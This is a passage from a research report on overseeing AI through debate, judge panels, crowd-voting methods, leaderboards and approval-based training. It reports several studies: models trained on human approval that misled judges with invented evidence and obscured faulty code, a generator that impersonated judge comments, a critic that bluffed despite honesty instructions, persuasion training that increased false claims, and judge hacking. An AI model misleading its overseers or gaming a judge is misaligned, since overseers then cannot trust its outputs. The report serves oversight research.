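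An opponent can help such a judge by finding the point on which the answer depends and offering evidence about it that the judge can check. In the programming example, the failing test case lets the judge reject the whole program after one short check. A correct quotation about a side issue doesn't settle the answer, even if it is easy to check. If the dispute depends on something the judge cannot follow, such as an unfamiliar medical mechanism, a second confident debater may leave the judge guessing between two answers, much as happened on Jiang and colleagues' hardest questions.

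Elasky and colleagues recommend that before relying on a judge and critic, developers test whether the critic is the better classifier and whether the judge checks what it is told. The first test requires questions with known answers, which developers will rarely have for the work they most need help overseeing. They would have to test on easier or better-understood problems and hope that the judge behaves the same way on that work.

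## When only a few people know the answer

A developer who does not trust a single judge can ask several and take a majority vote. This helps if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong (Condorcet's theorem), but on a hard question the experts who know the answer may be in the minority.

Experts can win a vote even when heavily outnumbered. Suppose 11 people in a group of 101 know the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the other 90 guess at random, their votes roughly cancel out, and the majority is right about 88 percent of the time. But if each of the 90 has a 60 percent chance of choosing the wrong answer, the majority is right only about 23 percent of the time. If that chance rises to 70 percent, the majority is almost always wrong. The experts lose when the others tend to make the same mistake, often because a widely known fact suggests the wrong answer.

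### Answers that beat expectations

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Giving more weight to confident answers did not help, because people on both sides were about equally confident.

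Their remedy is to also ask each person how many of the others will say yes. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average. People who think Philadelphia is the capital expect almost everyone to agree with them. People who know the capital is Harrisburg realise that many others don't, so they also expect a lot of yes votes. The real share of yes votes is lower than the average prediction, so the surprisingly popular answer is no.

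Prelec and colleagues work through this with a simplified model. Before considering their own evidence, people give Philadelphia a 7 in 12 chance of being the capital. They know that 20 people in 21 would say yes if it were the capital, and 2 in 3 would say yes if it were not. By the rules of probability, someone who says yes should be two thirds sure of it. That person's prediction for the share of yes votes is:

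2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or 86 percent

Someone who answers no should be five sixths sure of that answer, and predicts that 71 percent of people will say yes. Two thirds of people actually say yes, so the average prediction is that 81 percent will. People therefore expect 19 percent of the votes to be no, but 33 percent are.

The second column below applies the same model to Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. Here people start with more doubt that the city is the capital.

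| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have the same votes and confidence but different right answers, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The predictions provide the information needed to tell the questions apart.

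Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 percent on state capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge. On items where people also stated their confidence, the method made 24 percent fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

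The art test shows how a majority vote can hide what individual voters know. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared assumption once per voter. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50 percent to about 25 percent.

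These gains probably overstate what the method would achieve on ordinary questions. The capitals test named the largest city in each state, which people easily mistake for the capital. For the general knowledge test, the researchers picked questions so that the majority in a pilot had been wrong on about half. The groups were also small, with 20 to 51 people in most tests.

The method gains little if people cannot predict each other's votes. On most of the general knowledge questions, the average prediction was close to an even split, so the method had few chances to overrule the majority. It can also treat an obscure error as expert knowledge. If 10 percent of voters give an answer they read in the same false rumour, and people expect only 5 percent to give it, that answer is surprisingly popular.

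Voters can also cheat by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original method assumes people do not act strategically. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for accurate predictions to discourage this. Predicting votes is also harder when a question asks for a ranking, because five options can be ranked in 120 orders and nobody can sensibly predict the votes for each. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) asks people to predict only the others' top choice or a single ranking.

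A question site would have to hide its scores to use the method, because voters could otherwise copy their predictions from the page.

### Experts who agree across several questions

Another way to find experts is to look for people whose answers consistently match. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes a method of this kind that Li, Baba and Kashima introduced in 2017. The method combines several questions into a "hyper question", and two people agree on a hyper question only if they give the same answer to every question in it.

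Suppose five people answer three questions with four options each, and the right answers are B, D and A.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | B | D | A |
| Expert 2 | B | D | A |
| Guesser 1 | C | A | B |
| Guesser 2 | C | D | C |
| Guesser 3 | C | B | D |
| Most common answer | C (wrong) | D | A |

An ordinary vote gets question 1 wrong because all three guessers happened to choose C. If questions 1 and 2 are combined into a hyper question, the experts' answer of B and D wins with two votes, while C and A, C and D, and C and B get one each. The experts also win the other two pairs of questions. The method then turns each winning pair of answers back into votes on the single questions, and B wins question 1.

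This works because two people who are guessing rarely agree on several questions in a row. With four options per question, they agree on one question 1 time in 4, on two in a row 1 time in 16, and on three in a row 1 time in 64. Two experts agree far more often because they are both right.

But people who share a misconception also agree with each other, so the method would treat them as experts. Copies of one AI model pose the same problem, since they tend to give the same answers whether or not the answers are correct. The method also needs the same people to answer many questions. Stack Overflow users choose what to answer and vote on, so their choices may overlap too little for the method to work well.

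### When one person can convince a group

Discussion lets an expert explain the answer instead of just casting one vote. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tested whether good explanations persuade people or groups just follow their most confident member.

In the first experiment, 42 students solved short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but many people say the ball costs 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 on its own. After answering, each student read another student's argument, with no name or sign of confidence attached. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. None of the 35 arguments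 for a wrong answer persuaded a student who was right.

The second experiment used a logic puzzle. Paul is married and looks at Linda, who looks at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick. If she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly say that nobody can tell, because they do not know whether Linda is married.

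Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 39 percent switched after reading an argument for the right one. Confident people switched about as often as less confident ones. None of the 19 people who had understood the puzzle switched to the wrong answer. The researchers then changed the puzzle so that the same argument was no longer valid, and only 1 person in 26 was persuaded by it. People were therefore responding to the argument's logic, not just its wording.

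When students tried the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five, the share with the right answer rose from 22 to 63 percent. All 11 analysed groups in which at least one member had solved the puzzle adopted the right answer. In five of these groups, one person convinced others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, the person with the right answer was not the most confident member. Many students solved new versions of the puzzle alone afterwards, so they had learned the reasoning and not merely given in.

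Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". It depends on the answer being demonstrable, meaning that someone can prove it within a system the group shares, such as logic or arithmetic. The person who knows the answer must have the ability, motivation and time to prove it, and the others must be able to follow.

Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which arguments should matter most, and confidence has had more influence in other experiments. In one they cite, pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs chose the more confident partner's answer when that partner was right, and 7 of 12 pairs still did when that partner was wrong.

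People must also be able to discuss the answer, not just see it. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a counterintuitive right answer spread through large groups when members could argue, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. Scores on a question site are closer to the second case, since readers can see from them which answer others preferred but not why.

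According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion helps most when people disagree but share an interest in getting the answer right. Mercier distinguishes producing arguments from evaluating them, and argues that the more people disagree, the more time they spend evaluating, which leads to better results. Judges on a panel can share this interest in the right answer, but debaters who are each rewarded for winning do not.

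### Discussing an estimate

Discussion can help even when nobody can prove the answer. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer, and everyone answered all eight again.

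The main results come from 1,400 people in the 280 groups with complete records. The average of four group answers had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 original estimates. A second attempt without discussion reduced error by less than 3 percent, so extra thinking time cannot explain the gain. The group answers were also more accurate than seven simple ways of combining the members' first estimates, including taking the middle estimate or using the most confident person's.

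In a repeat with 100 students, participants said that sharing arguments and reasoning together had contributed most to their answers, and that following whoever sounded confident came second. People may have been able to reject a wild estimate, or work out a better one from something they knew, without being able to prove the exact figure.

After talking, members of a group gave more similar estimates, but the estimates of different groups moved further apart. People in different groups therefore made less similar errors, which cancelled out more when their revised estimates were combined. This reduced error by another 26 percent compared with using everyone from the same few groups. Voters who all see the same scores on a page are not separated in this way.

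When people estimate a number, a guess that is too high can cancel one that is too low. Yes-or-no questions lack this advantage, so if most groups choose the same wrong option, averaging their answers won't produce the right one. The benefit also appeared only after the researchers combined several groups, since one or two group answers were no better than the separate estimates of 5 or 10 people.

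### People who vote or talk after a debate

An October 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, added votes and discussion after AI debates. Its analysis covered 507 human judges and 100 pairs of claims on ten science and technology topics, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. In one pair, the true claim was that the United States held back an existing market for supersonic passenger flights by banning them in the 1970s. The false claim was that it had funded research into such flights but decided they were not viable.

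Each judge first chose a claim and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims over three rounds, or a single copy acted as a consultant and answered the judge's questions. The judge then chose again. Some judges afterwards discussed the debate in a chat room, either with one to three other people or with two AI models that argued for opposite claims.

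To study voting, the researchers later grouped judges who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three. The panel members voted separately, so their choices could not influence one another. In a confidence-weighted vote, one judge with a confidence of 95 can outvote two with confidences of 40 and 45.

| Method | Accuracy at the start | After debate or consultancy | After discussion | Significant gain? |
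|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – | Yes (p = 0.028) |
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – | No |
| One judge, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | No |
| Majority vote of three, debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | – | Yes (p = 0.028) |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | – | Yes (p = 0.028) |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% | No |
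| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% | No |

After a debate, 21 percent of the single judges corrected a wrong answer and 4 percent gave up a right one. After a consultancy, 20 percent corrected a wrong answer and 23 percent gave up a right one. Yet consultancy raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain than these figures suggest. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished 9 points apart, which could easily be due to chance with only 92 people in one and 80 in the other. Judges who began with a mistaken view of the general topic improved from 20 to 44 percent, still below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

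Most of the gain in the panels also came from the debate. Across the three experiments that supplied the panel members, about 59 percent of people were right after reading a debate. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of three independent voters with that accuracy should be right about 63 percent of the time, which is almost exactly what the panels achieved. Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of correct panels from 45 to 47 out of 72, a difference far too small to show that weighting works better than a simple majority.

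Other evidence suggests that confidence was some guide to accuracy. About 61 percent of all judgments were right, compared with 74 percent of those with a confidence of at least 75. A developer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, though this would settle fewer cases.

Discussion made the judges more confident but no more accurate. This result differs from those for the logic puzzles and the estimates, perhaps because the judges had already read arguments for both claims. They were not experts in the topics and the researchers had told them not to look anything up, so a judge with the right answer had little new to offer the others.

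### Panels of AI judges

The AI judges in the same study gained less from debate. When they judged with their own beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, a statistically significant gain, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, which was not significant. Three small open models also became less accurate, with a significant drop for Gemma-3-4B from 72 to 48 percent. These models strongly favoured whichever argument appeared first.

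AI judges already knew many of the answers, so the researchers also instructed some to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. Debate then significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

They used these instructed judges to build panels of three and seven, in which the judges with the true belief were in the majority or the minority by one. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others mixed five models, which were assigned different personal backgrounds.

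In panels of three copies, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 54 and 5 percent. Both differences were significant. The table shows how often judges gave up a minority position, by whether they started with the true or the false belief.

| Panel | Minority with the true belief gave up a right answer | Minority with the false belief gave up a wrong answer |
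|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of copies, correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones, even though the correct minorities were more confident on average. This gap was not significant in panels of three copies. In varied panels, wrong minorities gave way more often, and the difference was significant in panels of seven (p < 0.001) but not in panels of three (p = 0.21). The evidence that minorities conform is therefore much stronger than the evidence that wrong answers are more persuasive.

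Discussion significantly raised the accuracy of the seven varied judges, from 58 to 64 percent. For seven copies, it lowered accuracy from 51 to 48 percent, but the drop was not significant. The varied judges differed in both model and personal background, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

Requiring three copies to agree significantly lowered accuracy, from 49 to 44 percent. Panels failed to agree 4 percent of the time, and the researchers counted those cases as wrong, which may explain part of the fall. Voting did not significantly improve the copies' accuracy, and panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three.

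The instructions limit what these results show about ordinary AI judges. The researchers told each judge to answer from its assigned belief, but also to change its mind if it met strong enough reasons. A judge that switched may have been following the second instruction more closely rather than finding the other side more persuasive. The researchers also wrote the claims themselves and did not have experts check them.

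### Models that discuss without a judge

Many experiments called "multi-agent debate" have no judge and no assigned sides. Several AI models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own, then take a majority vote. This is more like a discussion among a panel of judges than a contest between two debaters. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how much of the benefit came from the discussion and how much from the vote, using five copies of a small model and averaging the results over seven tests.

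| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five copies vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five copies vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five copies vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Both models did best when they voted without discussion. For Qwen, almost all of voting's advantage over two rounds of discussion came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99 percent and discussion scored 76 percent. The two methods were about equal on the other six tests. A larger Qwen model gave similar results on the two tests that the researchers repeated.

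Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose each model's belief is a bag with three balls for the right answer and two for wrong ones, and the model answers by drawing a ball. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. On average, three of those answers are right, so the bag ends up with six right balls out of ten, and the chance of a right answer is still 60 percent. Any particular discussion may move the group towards the truth or away from it, but the average chance stays the same.

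The result follows from the assumption that models count answers and ignore the reasons for them. The students who solved the puzzle about Linda let one good argument outweigh several wrong answers. But the assumption fits these small models fairly well, because their average individual accuracy barely changed from round to round.

Choi and colleagues then made the models keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This improved the discussion, but with Qwen it still did slightly worse on average than voting before the discussion. When they instead made the models keep every correct answer, accuracy rose above 80 percent. That method requires already knowing the answers, so it can't be used in practice, but it shows how much more accurate discussion could be if correct minorities kept their answers.

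### Juries against judge hacking

Panels might also protect debate from judge hacking, in which debaters exploit a judge's systematic errors. In a 2026 paper, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that a varied jury might reduce the risk. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested some of the questions they left open, such as whether jurors should talk to one another and whether they should differ.

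Suppose a debater can steer the dispute to any of 1,000 claims, and a single judge is wrong about 50 of them. If three judges each make that many mistakes independently, the majority is wrong about 7 claims on average. With seven such judges, the average is below one. But if the judges are copies that make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong about all 50, however large the jury is.

Even seven mistakes may be enough for a trained debater that can find them. The October experiment did not test this, because the researchers told the debaters which claims to argue for and did not train them against the judges.

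Developers who use a jury would therefore need jurors who make different mistakes, and should record their verdicts before any discussion. Even then, only one juror may see the flaw. That juror can persuade the others if they can check the explanation, but will otherwise probably be outvoted.

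## What happens when AI systems are trained or selected to win approval

In most debate experiments so far, researchers did not train the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Training on verdicts lets a system adapt to whatever the judge rewards, as people on question sites adapt to votes.

### Site votes as training data

AI developers have used votes from question sites as training data since at least 2021. That year, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues built preference models to predict which of two texts people would prefer. Careful human ratings are expensive, so they first trained the models on public data. About 70 percent of it came from Stack Exchange, and the rest from Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that undid vandalism. Of two answers or comments, the one with more votes counted as better.

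After this stage, the larger models needed fewer careful ratings to learn other tasks, such as judging summaries. So they had learned something useful from the votes about what people prefer. But models that learned only to predict the better text eventually did worse than models that had skipped the stage. Askell and colleagues suspected that these models had picked up trivial features, such as length. The problem went away when they also trained the models to imitate the better text in each pair.

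*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much length matters. The researchers used 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers with different numbers of upvotes to train a reward model, which scores answers automatically in place of human raters. The reward model picked the answer with more upvotes in 70 percent of new pairs. They then trained a small language model to earn high scores from the reward model.

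The language model's average answer grew from 203 to 257 tokens (words or parts of words). AI raters preferred the new answers to the original model's 58 percent of the time. The researchers then dropped the reward model and rewarded the language model only for writing answers close to 250 tokens long. The AI raters preferred those answers 59 percent of the time.

The AI raters may also have favored long answers, so this result does not show whether either kind of training improved the answers. About half of the gain in reward remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length, so the votes did reward something besides length. But a developer who saw only the 58 percent figure could not have told whether the model had learned to answer better or just to write more.

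### Human approval without an opponent

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training models to win approval makes them mislead people. One small model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, while another wrote programs. People then judged each model's output from before and after training.

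The researchers hired 35 people with experience of similar reading tasks to judge answers about the passages. They had three minutes per question and could look at the passage. To judge the programs, the researchers hired 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers tried three rewards. For the passages, one reward model imitated people who had judged earlier arguments about similar questions, and another imitated votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two AI answers. For the code, the reward went to programs that passed the two simplest tests for their problem, because people in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

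| What the training rewarded | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted | Judgments that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: imitated judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages: imitated Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

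Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their mistakes much harder to spot. The figures for wrong answers cover only problems that a model got wrong both before and after training, so they do not reflect a change in which problems it failed.

People put at least as much effort into judging the models after training. They used the full three minutes for the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, so they could not check every claim. The trained model chose or invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

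In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded correctness itself. Accuracy improved, and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the damage came from rewarding an imperfect stand-in for correctness rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and are now old, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors.

More careful judging may not solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained models against AI judges that reason before they give a score. The models learned to write answers that fool AI judges. These answers also earned high scores from a stronger judge, whose reasoning the researchers had used to train the other judges, and on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that AI models grade. Approval from a second judge is therefore weak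 evidence if that judge has the same weaknesses as the first.

### Rivals who never answer each other

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) added competition between texts, but the model that writes them doesn't criticize the competing text. The model reads a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article and writes two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, then choose between the versions. El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of the audience chose. In a second method, they also trained it on the audience's comments.

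The audience sees only the two messages and cannot compare them with the original source. Neither message can include corrections to the other. This is like a question site without comments, where readers cannot test an answer.

The table gives the results of the second method. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50 percent would mean no gain.

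| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. In one pitch, a trained model invented the detail that a watch case was made of silicone. El and Zou emphasise that false claims in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189 percent, from about 17 posts in 1,000 to 48. The share of Llama's posts with false claims fell by more than a quarter.

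The paper's summary also wrongly pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation. The correct figure for Llama is 26.2 percent, so the mismatch does not exaggerate the harm in this case.

Real people also preferred the product descriptions Llama wrote after training to those it wrote before, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. The increase in false claims is less certain because GPT-4o did the labelling. When people checked 60 of its labels for false claims, they agreed with 54.

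El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and other demographic details instead of life stories. The trained models again won more approval, and misleading sales pitches rose by 18 percent on average. But election disinformation did not rise on average, and social media disinformation rose by an average of 9 percent, compared with 71 percent with the life stories. Competition for approval therefore does not always produce more falsehoods, because that depends on whether the audience likes them. A real audience might also look up a claim and punish a false one.

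### Leaderboards that rank AI systems by votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ask their own questions and vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Companies advertise the resulting ratings and use the votes in training, so a high rating works much like reputation on Stack Overflow. Voters do not see earlier votes, which avoids the social influence found on question sites, but an answer's style still affects their choices.

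*SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar site for questions about scientific literature, compares how strongly an answer's length affects votes on four sites. The effect was 0.33 on Search Arena, 0.27 on Vision Arena, 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.14 on SciArena. An effect of 0.25 means that a one-unit advantage in length raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50 to 56 percent. The chance is 58 percent for an effect of 0.33 and 53 or 54 percent for 0.14.

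Voters may also take citations as a sign of quality without checking them. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of AI models that search the web, found that voters favoured answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations had almost the same effect (0.27) as citations that supported a claim (0.29). Citations that contradicted a claim did not significantly reduce an answer's chances of winning the vote.

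Voters on SciArena were more discerning and preferred citations that matched the claims. A later analysis of the site's votes, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), found that these voters preferred fewer but more varied citations. The effects were only a few percentage points. Still, they suggest that a signal that is easy to exploit with one group of voters can be useless with another.

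A company can also adapt to voters without any training, by testing several versions of a model and publishing the one they like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies do this in private, and that Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that corresponds to winning 64 percent of contests.

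Some of the benefit of testing many versions is luck, because the best of ten noisy scores is usually too high. LMArena, as the site's operator was then called, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that two entries of the same model had scored 1069 and 1054, a 15-point difference that was within the margins of error of about 20 to 27 points. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, luck alone would add only about 15 to 20 points to the best of ten identical entries. Most of a 100-point gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the versions, though voters may prefer a version for its style rather than its accuracy.

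LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more.

The debate followed the discovery in April 2025 that Meta's entry differed from the Llama 4 model it had released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, the site said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site added the released version and changed its policy.

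By 2026, Arena's rules were stricter. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on April 30, says the leaderboard lists only models available to the public. The site publishes its ranking software and part of its data. A company that wants a score for an unreleased model must publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks of the score, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

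These rules make it harder to advertise one model and release another, but they do not help voters recognise a wrong answer. LMArena has worked on statistical corrections for the style and emotional tone of answers, but it also argues that it is good for models to adapt to what millions of people prefer. Adapting to these preferences is reasonable for tone and format, but for facts that voters cannot check, it leads to the problem that Wen and colleagues found.

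Arena has also started using evidence other than votes. In October 2026, its *Leaderboard Changelog* described a leaderboard for AI agents with a signal called Bash Reliability, named after a program for running computer commands. A failed command is evidence that does not depend on how well the agent writes.

### Training with a critic

Debate training adds the criticism that these contests lack. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate copies of itself about long texts. AI judges became more accurate when they judged the trained debaters. The researchers found no improvement when they trained consultants to persuade the judge without an opponent. As in the earlier reading experiments, they assigned the debaters' answers, so the study measured how well the judge chose, not whether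 the model learned to give better answers itself.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answers improved. It used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Zachary Kenton had also worked on the 2024 experiments that compared debate and consultancy without training.

1. A generator reads a competition-style maths problem and writes a solution. Its private reasoning stays hidden from the others.
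2. A critic reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge reads everything and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times, independently.
4. The generator's reward, r, is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour. The critic receives 1 − r. If six verdicts favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. The researchers use both rewards to train a single model that plays both roles. They never train the judge.

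The model was in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them in debate training only to measure progress.

They compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge saw the solution without a critique. In the other, the reward was based on the correct answers, which gives a rough upper limit on how well the other methods could do.

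| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised the peak by 2.1 points. Correct answers raised it by 4.7 points, so debate recovered this share of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 = 45 percent

The 45 percent figure is imprecise. The researchers combined three training runs without a critic and four with one, but had only one run with correct answers. If the true peak for that run were 75.9 percent, the lower end of its estimated range, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. The researchers also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

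### Why a steady judge matters more than the peak

Without a critic, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. A developer without the correct answers to check against would see only the reward and would have no reason to stop at the peak, so an extra two points of accuracy there would be of little use. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, so the developer would not have needed to stop at the right moment.

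To follow the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (A × D − B × C) ÷ √((A + B) × (A + C) × (D + B) × (D + C))

A and B are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge approves, and C and D are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that it rejects. Suppose a generator gets 70 of 100 problems right throughout training, but its solutions become more persuasive.

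| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions approved (of 70) | 63 | 68 |
| Wrong solutions approved (of 30) | 9 | 24 |
| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The reward has risen by 20 points, but the solutions are no better. The judge still gets 74 percent of its verdicts right but now approves most of the wrong solutions. In the real experiment, the MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

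Without a critic, the generator also learned to add remarks that posed as comments from the judge or an opponent. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not develop these habits, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

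The generator adapted to the judge more slowly in debate training, which complicates the comparison. To keep that training stable, Kenton and colleagues made each adjustment to the model about a quarter of the usual size and used only half of each batch to train the generator's solutions. Reward hacking may therefore have been partly delayed instead of prevented. Slower training alone does not obviously explain the higher peak, but a run without a critic at the same slow rate would help separate the effect of the critic from that of slower training.

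### Why the critics needed word limits

In early experiments, Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of the critic's critiques. The critiques became much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favor longer texts. A critic that always wins makes the debate useless for training, because the generator gets almost no reward whether it is right or wrong.

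The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for going over. This kept the contest balanced, although with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The generator's accuracy stayed stable even then. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake to a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

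Telling the critic to be honest did not work. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge, which would count as a failure. The critic conceded often at first but rarely by the end of training, since it was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. It learned the same behaviour as a critic told to make the strongest case against every solution. Some of its objections were sound, such as pointing out a skipped step, and others were quibbles about the problem's wording.

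Even when the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, training with these rewards brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. A model that had learned to mislead during earlier training might be harder to correct than one that was only following a prompt.

A second set of experiments used a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Here the critic relied mainly on bluffs, which the judge often accepted. Letting the generator reply to the critique raised accuracy close to that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The reply made no difference with the stronger judge. This difference between judges may explain why Elasky and colleagues saw little benefit from later speeches, since their successful judges could already check solutions themselves and their critics were not rewarded for bluffing.

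### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

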